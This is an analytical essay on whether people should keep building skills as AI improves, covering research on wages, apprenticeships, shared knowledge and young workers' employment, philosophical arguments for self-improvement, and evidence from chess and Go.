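| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
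| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

(The pay figures allow for inflation.)

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations by comparing official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018. They counted a task as more expert if its description used uncommon words that belong to a particular field. Pay tended to rise and employment tended to fall in occupations that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones. The reverse tended to happen in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones.

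This is good evidence that the same technology can raise the value of skill in one job and lower it in another, but weaker evidence about what happens to any one person. Half a million accounting clerk jobs disappeared, and if the least skilled clerks were the ones who left, average pay would have risen even if nobody got a raise. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the lost jobs, that computers made clerks so productive that firms needed fewer of them.

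People with the same job title can also fare differently. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) modelled how language models would affect office and administrative jobs. In their results, workers who specialise in processing information leave these jobs and lose pay, while those who specialise in dealing with customers and coordinating others stay and earn more. An office worker who wants to train can therefore list her tasks, cross out those a machine is likely to take, and see whether the rest are hard enough that few people can do them. If they are, getting better at them is probably worthwhile. If anyone could do them, she is better off training for another job.

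### Wages when machines can do all the work

Autor and Thompson's argument holds only if there are still tasks that only people can do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens to wages if no such tasks remain. He assumes that computing power grows without limit and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is achieved, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work given enough computing power.

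Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, without which it can. His possible examples of bottlenecks include producing energy and advancing science, and his examples of supplementary work include crafts and hospitality. In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes with people working alongside them, and people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. Either way, there is a ceiling on what a person can earn:

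wage ≤ price of computing power × computing power needed to do the same work

People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them with computers, because if they earned more, it would be worth replacing them. For example, a computer can replace an hour of work by the woman who makes B in a fiftieth of an hour. Machine time costs $1 an hour, so the ceiling on her pay is 2 cents an hour.

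Restrepo argues that the theory of comparative advantage predicts only that at least one side specialises, so expecting it to protect people by leaving each side its own speciality is a misreading. When machines are plentiful enough, they make both goods and set the prices of both, as the machine that rents for $1 an hour does.

Restrepo concludes that workers' share of national income falls towards zero, because the economy grows with computing power and wages don't. But total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of people could move to a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce and be better off. This argument works only if labour and computing power are the only scarce things. If the zone also needs land, it has to outbid the data centres for it, and wages could end up lower. Restrepo thinks this risk is limited, partly because AGI would help expand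 the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he points out, wages and income from land would still rise when added together, but people who own no land would receive only the wages, which could fall. Workers also have less bargaining power in a society that lives on income from land and computers than in one that needs their labour.

Individual workers can also suffer large losses that don't show up in total wages. If computing power is the main limit on automation, machines take over gradually and wages change smoothly. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, machines can take it over as soon as someone works out how. People whose skills are still needed then earn a large premium, which vanishes when the last of their tasks is automated. Training for such a skill carries a high risk of obsolescence but also offers high pay, so the extra $5,800 a year needed to justify a $10,000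 course at a 30% risk might be available for a while.

Judging by Restrepo's figures, his long run seems some way off. He puts the economy's peak computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. The comparison is very rough, because a computer may need far less capacity than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for long division.

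*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) is more pessimistic about wages. In its model, automation raises wages at first because the economy becomes more productive, but wages collapse as machines come close to being able to do every task. If there is always a large enough supply of tasks too complex for machines, wages rise forever. The two models conflict less than they seem to, because Restrepo compares wages with their level in an economy that has no computing power at all. Wages in his model can therefore climb for decades, drop sharply and still end above where they started. In that case, training near the peak would still be a bad investment because wages would soon fall.

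### Who pays for training

In the cases so far, the person who takes the course also gets the extra pay. A firm that pays for the course may not get its money back, because another firm can hire the person once she is trained. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that this makes firms reluctant to pay for skills that are useful elsewhere. Beginners usually can't pay either, since they have no savings and a bank can't repossess what they have learned if they don't repay a loan.

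Many professions got around this by having juniors do work that covered the cost of their training. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The firm recovers the cost of training her before she can leave, and she learns by doing the work. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm saves money, but she loses the work that paid for her training.

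In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) work out when apprenticeships survive AI. AI takes over the simple work, which raises the skill a beginner needs before she is worth employing. But AI can also make a fully trained person more productive, which gives the firm more to teach and more to bill for. They find that an apprenticeship is sure to be at least as profitable as before if a trained person using AI produces more than e (about 2.718) times what AI produces alone. If AI alone did work worth $100,000 a year, a trained person using AI would meet this condition by producing more than about $272,000 a year.

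A stripped-down version of the argument shows where e comes from. Suppose a trained lawyer produces X a year, and an apprentice works for almost nothing but can leave at any time and earn whatever she is able to produce. The firm must teach her slowly enough that she always has more to gain by staying. If training lasts T years and she discounts the future at a rate r, the most she can be producing after t years is:

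x(t) = X × e^(−r(T − t))

If training lasts T years, a trained lawyer produces X a year and the discount rate is r, the firm's revenue from a trainee, discounted to the start, is T × X × e^(−rT). This is highest when T = 1/r, so at a discount rate of 20% a year, training lasts five years. Her output at the start is then X/e, or 37% of a trained lawyer's, so the firm immediately teaches her enough to produce that much and teaches her the rest gradually.

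If AI alone can do less than 37% of what a trained lawyer does, it replaces only work that apprentices had already moved beyond, and the firm loses nothing. If AI can do 60%, nobody will pay for a beginner who does less, so the firm has to bring her to 60% at once. It can then keep her for only about two and a half years before she knows everything it can teach. Training her might still be worthwhile, but that is no longer guaranteed. Garicano and Rayo's newer version makes nearly the same comparison, between the graduate and a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

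The theory doesn't identify which professions are above the threshold. To find out, a firm would have to measure what its experts produce with AI and what AI produces without them, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). Apprentices could agree to lower pay for some years after training, or governments could subsidise them, but apprentices or governments would then be paying for training that contract review used to fund.

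Automation can harm training even if every beginner still finds a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners work beside an expert, pick up that expert's skill and later train beginners themselves. Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 beginners. If each working expert needs four beginners, the best 25 experts employ all of them, and the next generation learns only from the best quarter. If machines then do half of the beginners' work, each expert needs only two. The best 50 experts can now work, so output rises at once, but half the beginners learn from the second-best quarter and later pass on what they learned.

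Beginners would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no money, and a wage can't go below zero. So when these experts decide how many trainees to hire, they don't take into account what the training would add to the trainees' future earnings. In Ide's model, this can leave present and future generations, taken together, worse off than if nobody had adopted the machines.

AI could also have the opposite effect. If it reduces the time needed to supervise work, the best experts can take on more projects and train more people. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful case better, but he calls it preliminary and notes that there is little direct evidence on how technology moves beginners between mentors. His assumption that beginners end up exactly as good as their mentor is obviously too strong, but he cites evidence that people do learn from experienced colleagues. In a study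 of a large company by Emanuel and colleagues (2026), young engineers who sat near experienced ones received more feedback and later wrote better code.

The same problem arose earlier in surgery. Yao describes research by Beane (2019) on surgical robots, which let the expert surgeon control the whole procedure from a console. Surgeons needed less help from trainees, so the trainees got less practice, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Hospitals bought the robots to operate on patients, and the loss of training was a side effect.

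### Knowledge that people share

People who learn something often leave a trace that helps others, such as an answer on a forum or a correction to a manual. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a model in which AI reduces this by-product of learning. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) summarises and criticises it. In the model, people need both general knowledge, which society builds up slowly, and knowledge of their own situation. People who make an effort to learn gain knowledge of their situation and add a little to general knowledge. AI can supply knowledge of their situation without adding to general knowledge. If people respond by learning much less, society can get stuck with little shared knowledge, a state that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar call knowledge collapse.

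A simpler example shows how this could leave everyone worse off. Suppose that learning to solve a problem takes effort worth $100, is worth $120 to the learner, and is worth $80 in total to others, who read her notes. If everyone learns, each person gains $120 from their own learning and $80 from other people's notes, for $100 of effort. Each is $100 better off. Now suppose an AI supplies part of the $120 for free:

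| Value of the AI's help | What learning would add for the learner | Do people learn? | Each person's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $120 | Yes | $100 |
| $10 | $110 | Yes | $100 |
| $30 | $90 | No | $30 |
| $80 | $40 | No | $80 |
| $110 | $10 | No | $110 |

Each person is right to stop learning, because with the $30 AI they would put in $100 worth of effort to gain $90. But when everyone stops, they all lose the notes, and they are worse off than before the AI existed until it becomes worth more than $100 to them. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model also has a range in which a more accurate AI makes people worse off.

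*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. This seems serious, because an AI that added to general knowledge could make up for some of what people stopped contributing. The paper also objects that the outcome depends on how much people cut their effort when AI makes learning less rewarding, which nobody has measured. In the example, the outcome depends on whether people stop learning as soon as it no longer benefits them or continue out of interest or habit. The paper adds that people have raised similar alarms about many earlier technologies, and recommends better ways of collecting knowledge that people have checked.

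The limited evidence points both ways. Yao cites Shan and Qiu (2026), who found that access to ChatGPT led users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, to post more answers but shorter ones. The increase is evidence against a collapse, though shorter answers may teach less. He also cites an experiment by Fügener and colleagues (2021) in which advice from AI made each person more accurate, so each had a good reason to take it, but also made their answers more alike. People lost some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked, and groups that worked with AI were far less effective than groups without it.

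### Young workers since 2022

If AI is replacing the work that used to pay for training, firms should be hiring fewer beginners. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a US payroll company. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divides them into five groups.

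They find no sign that AI has destroyed jobs across the economy. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers in the exposed occupations therefore have about 19% fewer jobs than if their employment had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

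Firms hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but did not let go more of the young people they already employed. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and held up better where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear link to exposure. In the calculation for the $10,000 course, those who are hired may therefore still earn the extra $2,000 a year, but fewer people get it.

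Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as facts about employment and don't claim to show that AI caused them. Critics have suggested other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakens considerably after accounting for remote work. Remote work may make firms less willing to hire people who need supervision. Exposed occupations also employ more graduates, and the pandemic may have disrupted their education.

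Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect. The table shows how much worse employment did for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth:

| What the comparison allows for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points | 19 points |
| Interest rates | 18 points | 17 points |
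| Remote work | 15 points | 19 points |
| Share of graduates | 9 points | 6 points |
| All three | 8 points | 5 points |

Interest rates make little difference, although the measure of exposure to them mainly reflects goods-producing industries and may not suit office work. Remote work doesn't explain much either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on the payroll records and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler may have reached a different result because they used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

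Adjusting for education makes a much bigger difference. It halves the gap among firms followed since 2018 and cuts it by more than two-thirds among firms followed since 2021, and neither remaining gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. But language models are especially good at what people learn from textbooks, so AI may be hurting graduates because of what they were taught. If so, comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates removes part of AI's effect. The payroll records can't show which explanation is right.

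The gap also started from an unsteady baseline. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen about 30. About 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise. The remaining 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal, which should have stopped once employment was back to normal in late 2022.

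A bigger problem is that the gap between the most and least exposed occupations is much smaller in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the government's American Community Survey, with a plausible range from 5.5 points to slightly below zero. ADP's payroll sample overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring point the same way but depend more on the method of calculation. However, SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain.

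Large US firms have therefore probably cut back on hiring young people for jobs exposed to AI in many cases, but it is uncertain how much of the decline AI caused. A student choosing a course can take the weaker hiring into account without knowing its cause, though she would want to know whether it will last.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from books, with those that rely on tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice and from mentors. Young people's employment grew more slowly where codified knowledge matters most, but this pattern is no longer significant after allowing for education. Experienced workers' employment grew faster where tacit knowledge matters most, and this pattern remains significant after the same adjustment. If the pattern for experienced workers reflects what AI can't yet do, the skills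 most worth having are ones that people mainly learn on the job, and a student who can't find a firm to hire her can't get them from a $10,000 course.

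## Weighing reasons to improve that do not depend on being useful

Suppose a woman wants to learn Italian. A free earpiece translates every conversation perfectly and never breaks down, so nobody will pay her to speak the language and she'll never need it in an emergency. If she still has a reason to learn it, the reason can't be that Italian is useful. Philosophers have proposed several such reasons, most of them long before machines could translate anything, though some of these reasons do rely on usefulness.

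### Rusting talents

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagines a comfortably off man who would rather enjoy himself than develop a talent that could make him useful for all sorts of aims. Kant tests a choice by asking whether someone could will that everybody acted on the same principle. He accepts that a world in which everyone neglected their talents could exist, and gives the South Sea islanders as an example, though he had never been there. (*Kant's four examples*, an article on this passage, says that Kant specialists now pay more attention than ever to his writing on race.) But Kant thinks a rational being couldn't will such a world, because it necessarily wants its abilities developed for all the purposes they could serve.

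This last step fails in the case of the woman with the earpiece. If abilities are worth having because they serve our purposes, and a machine serves those purposes better, she can will a world in which everyone lets their Italian decline. Kant could reply that people don't know what purposes they will have later, so they should keep a broad range of abilities. That is a reason to keep them if machines can only translate, but not if a machine can do everything.

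Kant has a better argument in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he says that people owe it to themselves to develop their powers of mind and body, regardless of the advantages. A being that can set its own ends should make itself fit to pursue them. He leaves people free to decide which abilities to develop and how far, so the woman could do her duty by taking up the cello. The argument still applies when machines are better than people, but it gives almost no reason to develop any particular skill. A sceptic might also object that someone who sets her own ends and has a machine carry them out is still pursuing them. If so, the only abilities Kant's duty clearly covers are the ones she needs to decide what she wants.

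John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *On Liberty* (1859) he compares mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use, and says that people use their judgement only when they make a choice. Someone who merely follows custom doesn't choose, even if the custom is right. Mill also imagines automatons that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles and try court cases, and says that exchanging the men and women of his day for them would still be a considerable loss.

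The earpiece would give the woman more free time without replacing her. Tests on airline pilots partly support Mill's claim that abilities, like muscles, fade without use, but that doesn't show that a faded ability was worth keeping. His claim that people should judge for themselves even when someone else could guide them safely is about value, but it applies much more to choosing a career or a religion than to learning irregular verbs.

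### Enjoyment, and whether anything else matters

The woman would probably say she'd enjoy it. John Rawls generalized this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as the Aristotelian Principle. Other things being equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and they enjoy it more as the ability grows or becomes more complex. Someone who can play both checkers and chess will usually prefer chess. A machine that plays better doesn't take away this enjoyment, because it can't have the enjoyment for her.

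Rawls meant this as a tendency in human psychology. He noted that learning gets more taxing as people advance, so they stop when the strain outweighs the extra enjoyment. He also imagined a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and he accepted that counting grass is good for this man. By the same reasoning, if the woman tries Italian for a month and finds that she prefers television, his principle gives her no reason to continue.

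Hedonists, who believe that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well, would say this is the right answer. Jeremy Bentham wrote that push-pin, a children's game, is as valuable as music and poetry if it gives as much pleasure. This view explains well why nobody should make a miserable child practise the violin. It also means that a skill has to be judged against every other way of feeling good, including ways that take no practice.

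Robert Nozick tried to show that people care about more than their experiences. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he describes an experience machine, a tank in which scientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences in advance, but once inside you don't know you are in the tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. If they refuse even though the tank would feel better, they must want to do certain things as well as have the experience of doing them.

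People's refusal to plug into Robert Nozick's experience machine is weaker evidence that they value real activity than he thought. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to suppose that they had been in such a machine all along, and about half wanted to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in therefore probably comes from not wanting to leave the life one has, rather than from a preference for real activity.

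Nozick then described a less famous device that is much closer to AI. His "result machine" produces in the world any result that you would have produced. The results are real, as they are with the earpiece. The woman does talk to the waiter in Naples and get the table by the window, and only her own part in it is missing. Nozick was disturbed that such machines live our lives for us.

Whether it matters that people do things for themselves seems to depend on the task. If a machine files someone's tax return, she loses nothing. If it writes her last letter to a dying friend, most people would feel that something important was lost, even if the letter was better than the one she would have written. A theory that values doing things for oneself therefore has to explain why it matters for such letters but not for tax returns.

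### Why doing might be good in itself

Perfectionists in ethics think that developing and using human capacities is good in itself. Thomas Hurka gives a detailed version in *Perfectionism* (1993). He identifies the properties essential to human beings as living things as our physical nature and our ability to reason about what to believe and what to do. In his view, a life is better the further it develops these. Knowledge counts for more when it is general and explains many other things, so knowing the grammar of a language is worth more than memorising a phone directory. Aims count for more when they are complex and organise a large part of someone's life.

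On Hurka's view, it makes no difference that a machine's Italian is better than hers, because the machine's Italian isn't in her head. Hurka can also explain why nobody misses doing tax returns, because they take fairly little reasoning. The letter is harder for him to explain, since writing it may be simple.

Hurka has to explain why it is good to develop what is essential to us. He also has to argue that other striking human characteristics, such as making fires and killing animals for fun, aren't part of our nature in the relevant sense. He defends his theory largely by how well it fits the judgements people make on reflection about good lives, so someone who doesn't share these judgements has little reason to accept it.

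Perfectionism also gives less support to keeping old skills than it appears to, because it opposes letting abilities lapse only when people do nothing better with the time. If the earpiece saves the woman 500 hours of study and she spends them learning physics, Hurka's theory may well imply that she should buy it.

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) argues that achievements are valuable for the effort they take. It defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. A process is difficult if it takes intense effort, and it causes the product competently if the person understands well enough how their actions bring the product about. A gardener who breeds a blue rose by accident has therefore not achieved it. The effort can be valuable even when the product is worthless, because it exercises the will and reason. This is why climbing a mountain can be an achievement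 even though reaching the top is not useful.

A better machine doesn't reduce the value of an achievement if people don't use it. Climbing a mountain is just as hard after someone builds a cable car. But achievement takes difficulty and competence, and using the machine can remove either or both. This test is hard to apply to Alpöge's Riemann proof, because his claim to the achievement depends on how much work he did with Claude and how well he understood what that work would produce. A mathematician who now spends two years working to understand the proof can still achieve something, but can no longer be the first to prove the hypothesis.

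Machines can take away the part of an achievement's value that comes from its result. A doctor who independently discovers a cure in 2030, a year after a machine published it, has done something as difficult as if she had been first, but her discovery doesn't save anyone.

Bradford's account seems to imply that pointless difficulty is valuable. If effort is good, perhaps the woman should make learning her verbs harder by standing on one leg. A defender can accept that the extra effort would be worth something and reply that she'd do better to spend it on a second language. But this reply shows that the theory gives little guidance about which difficult things to do, since it gives the woman a reason to do something hard and Italian is only one option.

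### Leisure, and what a state may require

If a machine gives people back their time, they could just enjoy it. In his essay "In Praise of Idleness" (1932), Bertrand Russell imagined workers who make all the pins the world needs in eight hours a day, until an invention lets them make twice as many in the same time. He wrote that in a sensible world they would start working four hours a day, but in the actual world they keep working eight, there are too many pins, employers go bankrupt and half the workers lose their jobs. Russell blamed a belief that work is virtuous, which he thought had suited people who lived off the work of others.

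But Russell didn't want people to stop improving themselves. He complained that work used up city people's energy and left them with passive pleasures, such as watching films and football. He thought education should give people the tastes to use their leisure well, and he looked forward to a world in which anyone curious about science could pursue it and painters could paint without starving. So although his essay is a good argument against learning bookkeeping out of duty, it gives little reason to avoid learning Italian for pleasure.

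A perfectionist can accept someone's choice to spend her free time lying in the garden with her children. The perfectionist can say that her life would be better in one respect if she also developed a talent, but should admit that it might then be worse in others.

Even if perfectionists are right about what makes a life good, a government may not be entitled to act on it. Rawls asks what principles people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society or their own ideal of life. He argues that they wouldn't let the state promote one ideal over others, because they might hold a different one and have to pay for the state's ideal or live under it. On this view, a state can't tax people who like gardens to fund Italian lessons on the ground that Italian speakers lead better lives.

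Schools have to teach something, and it is hard to justify what they teach without ranking ideals. Joel Feinberg (1980) offered a justification that avoids this, which he called the child's right to an open future. An adult who can read is free to give it up, but a child who never learned can't choose a life that involves reading. This gives schools a reason to teach abilities that many adults will later drop. It doesn't determine which abilities to teach, because schools don't have time to keep every future open.

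Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), rejected neutrality altogether. He argued that people are free only if they have worthwhile options, and that the state should help keep these options available. It is plausible to worry about losing such options when people stop learning skills. If every Italian teacher retires and nobody replaces them, the woman is legally free to learn the language but has nobody to teach her.

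### When the tool is part of the person

All of this assumes that the woman with the earpiece can't speak Italian. Andy Clark and David Chalmers might question that. In "The Extended Mind" (1998) they describe Inga, who hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They say that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would count it as thinking had it happened inside the head.

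They don't count every tool as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can easily find what he needs in it and trusts what he finds. They are less sure about a further condition, that he consciously accepted the information at some time in the past. The earpiece meets the earlier conditions but not this one, because the woman has never thought about most of the sentences it gives her. If the earpiece were sometimes wrong, the same readiness to trust that helps make the notebook part of Otto's mind would be automation bias.

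The argument therefore works best for stored facts that someone has already accepted, and is weaker for a machine that composes or decides. Even if we accept it for the earpiece, it doesn't resolve the perfectionist's concern, because a process can belong to someone without exercising her abilities. The woman's stomach is part of her, for example, but she achieves nothing by digesting food.

The argument is still useful against the assumption that relying on a tool always makes a person less capable. The most famous version of that assumption is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells a story about the god Theuth offering writing to the Egyptian king Thamus, promising that it will improve people's memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people will stop exercising their memory and rely on marks outside themselves. He says they will read a lot without being taught, and will seem wise when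 they aren't. Socrates adds that a written text can't answer questions and only repeats the same words.

Thamus was at least partly right about memory, since few people today can recite an epic poem. He was wrong to expect people to become less wise as a result. Writing let them follow arguments far too long to hold in their heads, and compare what different people had said about the same thing. So people can lose an ability without declining in general if what replaces it helps them think about harder things.

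This doesn't show that every replacement will do so. A reader of Plato still has to follow the argument, whereas someone who asks a machine for the conclusion doesn't. Writing is also only one case, and people retell it because the warning turned out to be wrong. Thamus's complaint that writing would make people seem wise without being wise now looks stronger than his complaint about memory. The Turkish pupils who practised with a plain chatbot learned less than the others and didn't notice. Socrates' complaint that written words can't answer questions doesn't apply to chatbots, and getting answers may make it easier for people to feel that they have understood.

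### When the ability is moral judgement

Shannon Vallor extends the idea of deskilling to ethics in "Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age" (2015). She starts from Aristotle's view that people become honest or patient by repeatedly acting that way in situations that call for it. Through this practice they acquire moral skills, such as noticing that someone is embarrassed and working out how to respond. If machines take over the situations in which people practise, these skills may fade or never form. Her examples include autonomous weapons, digital media and robots that care for the sick and elderly.

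A man who looks after his elderly father learns when his father wants help and when he would rather struggle with his buttons alone. He also learns to stay calm when soup spills on the floor. A robot that did all of this better would spare the son a lot of exhausting work, but he might then never learn these things.

Losing moral judgement is different from losing Italian, because people use moral judgement to decide which abilities to give up. The woman can later ask whether abandoning Italian was a mistake, but she can't properly ask that about losing the judgement she needs to tell a good life from a bad one. Kant's and Mill's arguments also support keeping this ability more than any other, since the parts that survived concern the importance of setting one's own ends and making one's own choices. And some moral acts count only if the person does them. A machine can write a more graceful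 apology than most people can, but the person who was hurt wants to know that someone is sorry.

Vallor's argument is about what might happen, and she had no measurements of anyone's moral skill before and after a machine took over. She also thinks technology could improve moral skill. A son who gets a full night's sleep because a robot did the lifting may well be kinder the next day. Kumar and colleagues' experiment, in which an AI coached people in empathy, is also encouraging, although the people being coached did all the responding themselves.

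Suppose a machine gives better moral advice than nearly anyone, and people simply follow it. They might treat each other better than they do now, and someone who cares only about that should welcome the change. Mill would object that they had stopped choosing. His objection seems strong for moral questions, because people who do the right thing because they were told to can't tell when the instructions have become wrong.

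### A world in which nobody needs to work

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits imagined a Utopia where machines instantly provide everything, and thought that people there would play games. He defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but agrees not to carry it there, because otherwise there would be no golf. One inhabitant of Suits's Utopia still wants to build houses by hand and another still wants to make scientific discoveries, although machines could supply the house and the answer on request. The Grasshopper, Suits's main character, says that both are playing games.

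This describes the woman's Italian quite well. She wants to talk to people in Naples, and she leaves the earpiece at the hotel. Hurka argues in "Games and the Good" (2006) that games can be valuable because they are difficult and people play them partly for the difficulty.

Suits himself wasn't sure that people could live on games. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the inhabitants of Utopia decide that a life of only playing games isn't worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those built by machines, and Utopia collapses.

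In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for most people and that we should welcome its end, but he worries that automation will also cut the connection between what people do and what goes well in the world. People could respond by merging with machines to stay useful, which he calls the Cyborg Utopia, or they could give up on being needed and put their effort into games and other pursuits they choose, which he calls the Virtual Utopia. He prefers the Virtual Utopia, partly because people who upgrade themselves to stay useful may keep the competition and drudgery of work.

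Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a future with more capable machines. In what he calls shallow redundancy, nobody needs a job, but people still have reasons to exercise, study and bring up their children. In deep redundancy, these reasons weaken too, because a pill makes people as fit as running does, and a device could write fluent Italian into the woman's brain overnight.

Hurka's and Bradford's views agree about the earpiece but differ about the device, which would give the woman complete knowledge of Italian by morning. Hurka values knowledge as well as the pursuit of difficult aims, so he has some reason to recommend the device. On Bradford's account, fluency that took no effort isn't an achievement. If the woman would gladly accept the device, she wanted to be able to speak Italian, whereas feeling cheated by it would mean she wanted to learn the language.

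Bostrom thinks that quite a lot would remain even then, including pleasure, absorbing activities, and purposes that people set themselves. He also points to the ties between people. Suppose that the woman's mother-in-law is Italian and would be touched if she learned the language by studying it. Neither the earpiece nor the device can do this for her, because her mother-in-law wants her to make the effort. This reason would remain however much machines improved, and it also explains the letter to the dying friend better than Hurka's theory does.

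Danaher's answer and much of Bostrom's depend on people continuing to care about activities after machines have made human effort unnecessary. Nobody can test that for a whole society, but it has already happened in two games.

### Whether people kept playing chess and Go

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and chess programs are now far stronger than the best human players. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) calculates that Magnus Carlsen, at his highest rating, could expect to win only about 12 in 1,000 games against the program Stockfish.

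People still play chess against each other. According to Chess.com's *State of Chess* (2026), the site has 250 million registered users, who played 23,035,551 games against each other on 17 February 2026. Many of those accounts may be idle, so the number of games is better evidence of how much people play. People are also still interested in what other people can do. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) links recent growth to events such as an Indian teenager becoming world champion and a documentary about the grandmaster Judit Polgár.

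Go is an older and more complex board game, in which players place stones to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Lee (2024) says in *8 years later* that Go became even more popular in Korea after the match, though he was writing for the blog of Google, which owns DeepMind.

This supports Rawls and Suits, but it may be weaker evidence about people who were at the top. Almost none of Chess.com's users were ever going to be the best in the world, so they lost nothing when a machine took first place. Lee retired three years after his defeat. In a forum post, smatovic (2026) quotes him telling *MIT Technology Review* that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art.

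Machines are also unusually unlikely to replace people in games, because the point of a game is the players' own effort and the rules can ban help. A client who needs a contract translated doesn't care whether it took anyone effort. Chess and Go are therefore evidence that people will keep up a skill they enjoy when they have an audience and opponents of their own level, but not that people would keep translating contracts for fun.

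### Whether Go players kept improving

Go players could have kept playing without improving. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, to choose a move in the same position, and estimated how much the human's move reduced the chance of winning compared with KataGo's.

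The quality of Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance per move. If these gains simply added up over the 30 moves each player makes in the opening, they would raise a player's chance of winning by about 18 percentage points against an opponent who played as before.

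The researchers also identified the move in each game where the sequence of play first differed from every earlier game on record. After 2016, these novel moves came earlier in the game, and their quality rose by about 1.1 points, almost twice the rise for familiar moves. Novel moves were about 0.6 points worse than familiar ones before AI, and only about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

Lee's remark about answer keys suggests that players improved by memorising the machine's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this by removing the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had still improved. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, when nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices. Memorisation therefore can't explain all of the improvement, but it may explain much of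 it, because the first test didn't remove memorised moves that were another program's top choice or KataGo's second choice.

The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI. But the quality of play had been almost flat for decades and rose just as the programs appeared, which makes other causes less likely.

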